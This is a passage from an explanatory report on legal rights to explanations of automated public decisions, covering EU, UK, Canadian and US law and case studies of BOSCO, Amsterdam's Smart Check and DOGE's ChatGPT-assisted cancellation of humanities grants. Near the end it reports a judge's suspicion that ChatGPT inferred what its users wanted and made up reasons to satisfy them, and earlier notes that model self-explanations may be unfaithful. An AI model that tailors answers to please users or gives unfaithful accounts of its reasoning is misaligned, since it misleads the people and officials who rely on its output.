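If caseworkers accept nearly all of the benefits model's recommendations, those recommendations could count as decisions in the same way. A high acceptance rate does not prove that caseworkers draw strongly on the model, because careful caseworkers would also agree with an accurate one. The earlier test, which mixes false recommendations to refuse benefits into ordinary work, would give better evidence. If caseworkers accepted most of the false recommendations, the office could hardly deny that it draws strongly on the model. The SCHUFA ruling concerned a score that one organisation passed to another, so it does not settle how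 courts would treat a model used within a single office. But an office that drew just as strongly on its own model would have a weak case for being treated differently.

### The phone contract case

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. Legal scholars long disagreed about whether this meant only a limited right to information or a full right to an explanation, as *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) describes. The GDPR mentions an explanation of the individual decision only in recital 71, part of the introductory text, which guides interpretation but creates no rights by itself.

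A dispute over a mobile phone contract largely settled the question. An Austrian operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", but the information it sent her suggested that her credit was good. An Austrian court ruled that the company had to give her more information but did not specify what.

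A court in Vienna then consulted an expert, who wanted the company to disclose the data it had used about CK (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which people receive the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

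In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision-making mechanism works and of the result it produced for them. The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining it. The court reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it.

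The words "actually applied" come close to legally requiring that an explanation be faithful, since even a clear and plausible account of some other procedure would not satisfy them. In CK's case, the court therefore held that the company must explain any difference between her real result and the one it had told her about. But the explanation must also be short and clear, which rules out the most complete descriptions of a neural network.

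The judges suggested that, in a case like CK's, a counterfactual explanation could meet both demands. It would tell the person how much a change in their data would have changed the result. The judges left the Austrian court to decide whether this would be enough for CK.

The ruling also weakens some earlier national decisions. Górski cites courts in Amsterdam and Austria that required companies to disclose only the general weight of each factor across all cases. He points out that these weights can mislead, because a model might give income half of the weight on average even though credit history decided a particular person's case. The CJEU now requires an explanation of "the result of that decision", which general weights alone do not provide.

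A benefits office that rents its model might want to cite the supplier's trade secrets instead of explaining a decision to the claimant. According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an organisation that does this must give the disputed information to a court or the data protection authority, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot contain a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

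### The AI Act and its uncertain starting date

The right that CK used does not apply if a caseworker really decides the claim. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers many of these cases because it does not require the decision to be solely automated. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, such as one that public authorities use to assess whether people are entitled to essential benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

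She can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The article excludes systems for critical infrastructure, allows exceptions in other laws, and applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

The wording of Article 86 covers the decision and the system's part in it, but does not mention the system's logic. The office could write to the claimant that a language model compared the file with the rules and recommended refusal, that a caseworker reviewed the recommendation, and that she refused the claim because the March record was missing. Such a letter arguably meets the wording even if the model recommended refusal because of the claimant's address. A court could be stricter and read "meaningful" as the CJEU read it in the GDPR, in which case the letter would also have to be faithful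 to what the model did.

It is also unclear when claimants can start using this right. The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For systems listed in Annex III, those duties now start on 2 December 2027. The amendment postpones Article 6, which sets out which systems are high-risk, but not Article 86. A claimant could argue that she already has the right because Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III. The office could answer that no system is legally high-risk until Article 6 applies.

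The rules for existing systems could delay the right further. If an organisation starts using a high-risk system before December 2027, the Act covers that system only once its design changes significantly. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. On the reading least favourable to the claimant, an office that introduced its model in 2026 and made no significant design changes would not owe her an Article 86 explanation until that date. Her rights under the GDPR apply in the meantime, but only if the model in effect made the decision.

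### Systems that change their own rules

The EU directive on passenger data requires authorities that screen airline passengers' data for signs of terrorism and serious crime to use criteria set in advance. In 2022 the CJEU held in *Ligue des droits humains* (case C-817/19) that this requirement rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention and review. It added that the opacity of AI can make it impossible to understand why a program flagged someone. Górski concludes from the ruling that AI can produce decisions whose reasoning nobody can trace, and so deprive people of their right to an effective remedy.

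*Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) reads the judgment as requiring both global and local explainability, meaning that people must be able to understand both the system as a whole and individual results. If that reading is right, the court required more than Article 86 does. But the case concerned mass surveillance under a particular directive, so its standard does not automatically apply to a benefits office.

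France's Constitutional Council had reached a similar result in 2018 (decision 2018-765 DC), in a ruling that does concern ordinary administrative decisions. It reviewed a law that let public bodies make some decisions about individuals by algorithm alone, and accepted it on the condition that officials control the algorithm well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in a form she can understand, how they applied it to her. A public body cannot base such a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the body's control and approval.

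A typical language model does not revise its rules while it assesses claims, because its parameters stay fixed until someone trains it again. An office could therefore argue that neither ban covers its model. That argument fails if the office keeps retraining the model on recent decisions without checking the results. Even with checks, it is doubtful what approval would mean, because nobody wrote the model's rules or can read them. Officials can approve only how the model performs on test files.

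French law requires a detailed and intelligible explanation whether or not the model keeps learning. This is the harder condition to meet, because stopping a model from learning is much easier than explaining what it has already learned.

### Britain, Canada and the United States

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the ban in Article 22 with a general permission, except for decisions that use especially sensitive data. An organisation that makes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement must tell the person about it and allow them to comment, to obtain human intervention and to contest the result.

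British public bodies also have duties under the common law, the rules that judges have developed case by case. It contains no general duty to give reasons, but courts require them where withholding them would be unfair, as the House of Lords did in 1993 for prisoners serving life sentences. Reasons must be intelligible and adequate, so that the reader can understand why the authority decided as it did. Courts are also wary of reasons that an authority first gives after someone has challenged its decision.

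This duty covers the reasons for the result, not the logic of the system. A refusal letter could satisfy it with the sentence "We refused your claim because the income record for March is missing", if the caseworker relied on that reason. A claimant who could show that her address had influenced the refusal could challenge it on a separate ground, because public bodies must not take irrelevant considerations into account. But the letter would give her no evidence of that influence.

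Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, combines all of these elements. As amended in 2023, it requires a department that uses a system above the lowest impact level to help refuse a benefit to send an explanation with the decision. The explanation must describe in plain language the system's role, the data and criteria it used, and the output it produced. It must also justify the decision and name the main factors behind it, so neither a legal reason nor a description of the software is enough by itself.

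The United States has no general right to an explanation, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out. Lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit. In 2022 and 2023 the federal consumer finance regulator issued guidance that they could not use a model's complexity as an excuse for failing to do so. It withdrew that guidance in May 2025, but the statute still requires lenders to give reasons. A Colorado law that requires explanations of consequential decisions takes effect on 1 January 2027.

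Courts can set aside a federal agency's action if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". A 1983 Supreme Court ruling on car safety requires agencies to examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts and their choice. Courts judge the action by the reasons the agency gave when it acted, not by reasons it comes up with later.

This matters for explanation methods because an agency would use most of them after making its decision. Suppose an official refuses a claim because a record is missing, and tests later show that the model's output also depended on the record being missing. The tests support a reason the official already had. If she had no reason and only followed the model, the tests cannot supply one.

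American courts can also reject a false reason. In 2019 the Supreme Court sent back the government's decision to add a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that the stated reason was contrived. Ben, the official who searched the file for a presentable reason to refuse, did something similar. But courts rarely look into officials' real motives without strong evidence, so most people in his claimant's position would have only the reason given in the letter.

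In guidance issued in April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to test high-impact AI systems before using them, monitor them afterwards, and give affected people access to human review and appeals where appropriate. These measures can catch wrong decisions even when nobody can explain the model.

### Whether an office could comply with a language model

How hard it is to comply depends mainly on what the office has to explain:

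| What the office has to explain | What it could provide for a language model | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| The system's role in the procedure | Which steps the model carried out, who reviewed them and how often reviewers disagreed | Very little, if the office keeps good records |
| The system's logic | The data, the office's instructions to the model and test results from many files | The rules the model learned in training |
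| The reasons for the result, if a caseworker decided | The caseworker's own reasons | Any influence of the model that she did not notice |
| The reasons for the result, if the model decided | How the recommendation changed when the office changed the file | Any cause that nobody tested |

The office's instructions to the model are only partial evidence of the logic. The CJEU asks for the principles "actually applied", and a model does not always follow its instructions. It may use an address even if the office told it to ignore addresses. Listing the data used is not enough either, because the model processes everything in the claimant's file and the list would cover the whole file. The claimant needs to know which items affected the decision.

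Attribution scores can resemble the statement that failed in CK's case. In the earlier example of two rules, the missing record and the address had equal scores under either rule. Telling the claimant that they had equal weight would be much like Dun & Bradstreet's "equal weighting" statement.

A full attribution graph is close to the step-by-step description that the CJEU considered too long. A pruned graph may be short enough, but it describes a replacement model and leaves out parts of the computation, so it does not fully show what the original model "actually applied". Self-explanations are concise and easy to read, but the office cannot tell from the text whether they are true.

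Running the model on changed versions of the file comes closest to the CJEU's suggestion. It also suits models that choose tokens at random. The office could report, for example, that the model recommended refusal in 19 of 20 runs on the original file and in 18 of 20 runs with the March record added. The claimant would learn that the record made little difference and could ask what did.

However, such tests cannot cover everything. Suppose the file contains 12 items of personal data, each of which the office can keep or replace with one alternative. Changing one item at a time takes 12 extra runs, and changing each pair takes another 66. Testing every combination, including the original file, takes $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ runs, or 81,920 if the office repeats each one 20 times. An office might do this for a disputed claim, but it could not fit thousands of results in a concise letter. Someone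 would have to choose which results to report, and could leave out the result about the address.

The office should therefore not make that choice alone. It could give the claimant a short summary and let her name further changes to test, while an authority or court examines the full results. The CJEU already takes a similar approach to trade secrets, letting an independent body see more than the claimant does.

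### Critics and defenders of the current rules

*The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked legal experts what they thought of several explanation methods applied to a credit decision. Their views ranged from sceptical to optimistic, and the study could not establish that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. It appeared shortly before the CJEU's ruling in CK's case, so the experts had not seen the court's suggestion about changes to a person's data.

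Other critics doubt that better explanation methods would solve the problem. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) argues that such methods struggle to produce what lawyers normally regard as an explanation. *An Uninterpretable Right* calls the new rights reassuring but misleading, because legal reasoning and machine reasoning differ. On this view, even a perfect description of the activations behind a refusal would fail as an explanation, because it would contain no legal reasons.

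Górski warns that technical explanations can create a "regulatory fiction", in which organisations formally comply but give people nothing they can use. Like Zerilli and colleagues, he thinks automated decisions need the kind of justification that people give for their own decisions. A judge who cites an expert's opinion, for example, must also give her own reasons for relying on it. Górski wants banks that use credit scores to do the same by setting out the facts, the relevant rules and the argument that connects them.

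A letter of this kind would help the benefit claimant more than a list of weights, because she could check whether the record is missing and whether the rules require refusal. But Ben could write an excellent letter like this too. Górski says the right to an explanation should include a legal justification as well as a technical explanation, and the benefits office needs both. The claimant can use the justification to contest the reasoning and the tests on her file to contest how the model used her address.

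*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about the technical part. It translates the AI Act's requirements into properties of explanation methods (faithfulness, robustness and complexity) and marks each as mandatory, desirable or unspecified. It then ranks the methods by their potential to comply, which gives offices a practical way to choose between them. But a method's general rank does not show that it explained a particular refusal faithfully, and the results for large language models vary a great deal between models and tasks.

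The better defence of the current rules is that they require less than some critics assume. Under official guidelines that the CJEU cites, organisations need to give the rationale or the criteria behind a decision, but "not necessarily a complex explanation of the algorithms used". No rule described here requires a complete account of a neural network. An office that tested how the most important changes to the claimant's file would affect the outcome, reported the results honestly and gave its legal reasons would have a reasonable case under the GDPR, even if some causes remained unknown.

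The case would be weaker if the claimant asked about something the office had not tested and could not test. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that explanation methods alone do not satisfy the right to contest a decision. It also questions whether an organisation should automate decisions at all if it cannot give people enough support to contest them. For the benefits office, that support would include the rules, the evidence in the file and a caseworker with the authority to overturn the refusal.

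## Three public decisions and their explanations

Journalists, campaigners and courts have examined several systems that helped public bodies decide who gets money. In Spain, a program called BOSCO decides who gets help with electricity bills by following rules that programmers wrote. Smart Check, which Amsterdam built to select welfare applications for investigation, was a statistical model simple enough for people to read. In the United States, officials used ChatGPT, whose rules nobody can read, to help choose which humanities grants to cancel.

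### BOSCO and its source code

Spain introduced a discount on electricity bills in 2009 for an estimated 5 million households. After a court ruling in 2016, the government had to make the conditions stricter, and existing recipients had to register again by the end of 2018. The ministry in charge used BOSCO to check whether they qualified.

The number of people receiving the discount fell from 2.4 million to about 1.5 million under the new system, and an estimated 4.5 million qualified, according to *The social value of the freedom to study source code* (2026) by the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE). FSFE campaigns for public bodies to publish their code. These figures do not show that BOSCO made mistakes, because the new conditions were stricter and many people who qualified may never have applied.

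Individual cases are better evidence. Several people whom BOSCO had rejected contacted Civio, a non-profit in Madrid that investigates the public sector. One was a widowed pensioner who had applied because of her low income. Her status entitled her to the discount even if her income was above the limit, but BOSCO automatically rejected her.

Under the rules, an applicant could therefore qualify either by having a low income or by belonging to certain groups. BOSCO gave the pensioner the result she would have got if only her income counted. If her data were correct, this one case proves that the system departed from the law. It does not show how many other people the fault affected, or whether it was in the code, the application form or the way the two worked together.

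Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* also lists case files that include a functional analysis of the program and a set of use cases, which the ministry supplied after a request from Spain's transparency council. Such documents describe what a program is supposed to do. If a programmer left out a condition, the documents could still match the law exactly, making them plausible but not faithful. The code is the faithful explanation, provided it is the version the ministry runs.

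Civio asked for the code, but the transparency council refused, citing intellectual property and personal data. Courts sided with the government in 2022 and 2024. According to Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024), the court in the second case accepted a government report's claim that people who knew the code could attack the ministry's systems, use them to mine cryptocurrency and reach the tax agency's data.

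In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to release BOSCO's code. The court considered automated decisions often essential, but it treated access to public information as a constitutional right. It held that the government could not refuse a request just by citing intellectual property or security, and had to weigh those interests against the public's interest in checking the program. That public interest was strong because BOSCO affects people who struggle to pay for energy. The code contained no applicants' personal data. The court added that openness could improve security by encouraging the ministry to take more care and letting outsiders find weaknesses.

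A faithful explanation could have changed the pensioner's result. If her refusal had stated that BOSCO compared her income with the limit and did not consider her status, she or a caseworker could have checked this against the rules and found the mistake. With the code, Civio can look for similar mistakes that affect people who never complained. Civio would still need applicants' data to check individual decisions, because even a correct program will refuse eligible people if it receives the wrong income figures.

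In its account of the case, Civio explains what the code will allow it to check but reports no results yet. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Civio was preparing to request algorithms used in social security and public employment services.

The same kind of access would reveal much less about a language model, because what it learned is in its parameters, not its code. If a benefits office published the code and the parameters, outsiders could test the model as often as they liked, but they could not compare it with the law line by line.

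### Smart Check, a model people could read

Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants and find problems in a higher share of the cases it investigated. It also wanted to treat vulnerable groups fairly and do better than its caseworkers. An application flagged by Smart Check went to an investigator rather than being refused automatically. The investigator could ask for bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit her at home.

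The city chose a type of model called an explainable boosting machine. It learns a separate curve $f_j$ for each feature $x_j$, which here means a fact about the applicant and not a direction inside a network. In its basic form, the model adds up the values of the curves and a constant $\beta_0$, and turns the total $t$ into a score between 0 and 1:

$$t = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{15} f_j(x_j), \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

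Smart Check used 15 features and flagged applications with a score above 0.56. Suppose the model's constant is −0.5, one feature adds 0.9, and the other 14 together subtract 0.1. The total is 0.3, which converts to a score of 0.57, so the model flags the application. If the first feature added only 0.8, the score would be 0.55 and the model would not flag the application. Unlike Shapley values for a neural network, these contributions are the numbers the model itself adds to compute the score, so an explanation that lists them is faithful.

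In 2023, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports asked Amsterdam for the code and documents for its welfare fraud algorithm and received them immediately. It published the results in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. None of the algorithm's 15 features stated an applicant's gender or ethnic background, but the designers knew that some could be correlated with these traits.

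The training data, which came from past investigations, also had problems. The city admitted that its staff had relied partly on subjective judgement when they labelled applications as worth investigating. More than half of the applications in the data had that label, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent. If 7 percent is also the true share, and the applications are otherwise similar, a score of 0.57 learned from evenly split data corresponds to a real chance of only about 9 percent that an application is worth investigating, though the curves would be just as readable if the score were accurate.

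To judge whether the model was fair, the city had to choose a measure. These are the results for its original model:

| Measure | Dutch citizens | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of applicants the model flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

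The four measures come from the same decisions, but the first three suggest bias against people without Dutch citizenship and the last suggests bias against citizens. The figures imply that about 47 percent of the citizens in this data needed investigation, compared with about 60 percent of the others. When the shares differ like this, reducing the gap on one measure tends to widen the gap on another. The labels may have caused part of the difference, since they reflect whom earlier investigators found suspicious.

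The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of unnecessary investigations evenly. It then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts check the flagged ones, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30 percent more often than citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. Caseworkers were also biased, but they wrongly investigated women more often than men.

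The city tried to correct the model by changing how much each training example counted. Suppose 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants have the label "worth investigating". If each of the 40 gets a weight of 1.25 and each of the 60 a weight of 0.83, both groups have a total weight of 50. The applicants without the label are also reweighted to a total of 50 per group, and the model no longer learns that non-Western applicants are more suspicious. This almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities. The city did not try to correct other gaps, and the one between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

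From June to August 2023, Amsterdam used the corrected model on all new applications. The model wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch citizens more often than other applicants, the opposite of the original bias. The city carried out more investigations and was hardly any better at finding applications that needed one. In late November 2023, it announced that it was shelving the project.

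Lighthouse Reports attributed the extra investigations to the threshold of 0.56, which was probably too low for a population in which few applications need checking. It found the reversed bias harder to explain, even with the model's code and the pilot's results. Its audit was limited because privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran the tests itself and sent back totals. The city also could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results.

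A more faithful explanation would have changed little here, because the city already had a faithful one. An applicant could see from the curves which facts had raised her score, and correct any that were wrong. But neither she nor the city could learn from them whether the model wrongly flagged women more often than men. To find that out, someone had to investigate the flagged applications and count the mistakes in each group. This result is compatible with Rudin's argument for preferring readable models, but readability does not replace such a count.

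A council of welfare recipients, who could not read the code, also sharply criticised the project when the city consulted it, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. Amsterdam still handled Smart Check better than some other public bodies handled similar systems. It measured its model's mistakes, stopped when the results were bad and let outsiders examine them. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never checked its model for bias.

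### ChatGPT and 1,400 humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities is a US agency that pays for research, books, archives and museum projects. In January 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to end grants for "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), a term for efforts to include historically excluded groups. In early April, more than 1,400 grant holders received notice that their grants, worth over $100 million in total, had been canceled.

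McMahon (2026), in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, reconstructed how this happened. She is the federal judge in New York who heard the lawsuits by scholars and their associations. The agency's staff first rated grants by how closely they related to DEI and similar subjects. Then Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh took over. They worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a unit that Trump had created to cut spending, and neither had any experience with public grants or the humanities.

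Fox searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay". He also gave descriptions to ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He instructed it to begin with "Yes" or "No" and add an explanation, all in under 120 characters. According to court exhibits published by the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs, he did this for 1,162 grants. Because the answer came first, each explanation was written after the fact, unless the version Fox used produced hidden reasoning before answering. He did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the applications.

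One of the grants was for a history of how the plastics industry changed building codes and waste rules in American cities. ChatGPT answered "Yes", explaining that the industry had "influenced municipal government officials to favor plastics" and that this affected waste management. The explanation is a fair summary of the project but contains no reason to connect it with DEI, as anyone who read it critically would have noticed.

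The agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, noticed such problems. Nobody had told him that the explanations came from ChatGPT, but on 1 April he emailed Fox to ask that grants be spared if their explanations showed no connection to DEI. In the same email, he acknowledged that the decision belonged to Fox and Cavanaugh, and they refused. McDonald could see some of the mistakes by reading the explanations critically, but he had no power to correct them.

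Grant holders did not receive these explanations. DOGE staff wrote the letters and sent them under McDonald's name. One version stated that the grant no longer served the agency's priorities and that it "materially fails to comply" with its terms, but DOGE had not checked whether individual recipients had broken the terms of their grants. The letter also mentioned the president's agenda, which was closer to the truth, but it did not mention DEI, the searches or ChatGPT.

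The court also received an incomplete record at first. The government submitted 27 documents and presented them as complete, but none of them explained how the grants had been selected. McMahon ordered it to produce the rest. It then produced about 3,700 more documents, which first revealed the word searches and the use of ChatGPT.

### What the court decided

On 7 May 2026, McMahon ruled against the government on three grounds. It had violated freedom of speech by cancelling grants because of the views it saw in them and their association with the previous administration. It had violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by using race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to choose which grants to cancel. And DOGE had no legal authority to cancel the agency's grants.

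The ruling did not rely on any explanation being unfaithful. The plaintiffs also argued that the cancellations were "arbitrary and capricious", the standard American courts use to examine an agency's reasoning, but McMahon did not decide that claim. The ruling therefore does not establish that a public body must know why a language model gave an answer.

The government argued that if grants had been classified by viewpoint, ChatGPT had done it. McMahon rejected this, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. She found no evidence of "any meaningful review" of whether the explanations made sense, and the government could not name a case in which Fox had disagreed with ChatGPT's answer and kept a grant.

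However, a careful review would not have justified the cancellations, because an official's independent reasons must also be lawful. If Fox had read every application and correctly identified every project connected with DEI, he would still have selected grants by viewpoint, and DOGE would still have lacked authority. McMahon writes that it did not matter whether the classifications were coherent.

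The government's main defence was that it does not have to pay for every kind of speech. McMahon accepted the principle but answered that Congress had set no such limit on these grants. Congress had told the agency to support work that reflects the country's diversity, including the culture of minority and tribal communities.

She used ChatGPT's explanations in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In one passage, she suspects that ChatGPT detected what its users wanted and made up reasons to satisfy them. In another, she treats hundreds of its explanations as proof that it had classified grants by race, sex or another protected characteristic. One of these grants was for a film about the Colfax massacre, an attack on Black Americans in 1873. ChatGPT's reason was that the film explores an event that "significantly impacted Black civil rights". Fox testified that he agreed with this reason.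 Asked why such a film would be DEI, he answered, "It's focused on a singular race." His agreement made it the government's reason, so nobody had to establish whether it had actually produced ChatGPT's "Yes".

Someone could have tested whether the word "Black" affected ChatGPT's answer by removing it from the description and running the prompt several more times. If the answer had changed to "No", the test would have supported the equal protection claim. If it had stayed the same, ChatGPT's explanation would have been incomplete or false, but Fox would still have cancelled the grant for the reason he gave in court. A faithful explanation of the model's output would have helped someone find bad classifications, but no test result could have justified the decision.

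A faithful account of how the officials decided made much more difference. In 2025, before the government handed over the documents, McMahon temporarily blocked the cancellations on free speech grounds. But she found that the plaintiffs had not shown they were likely to win on their claim that DOGE lacked authority. With the full record, they won on that claim too. They added their equal protection claims only after the documents showed how Fox selected the grants. If the letters had described the procedure honestly, grant holders would have had this evidence from the start.

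McMahon permanently barred the government from cancelling the grants, Collins reported for the Associated Press in *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (2026). She also prohibited it from spending the money on anything else, according to the law firm Feldesman's summary, *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026). The outcome is not final because the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit is considering the case, including whether the cancellations violated equal protection, according to Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*.
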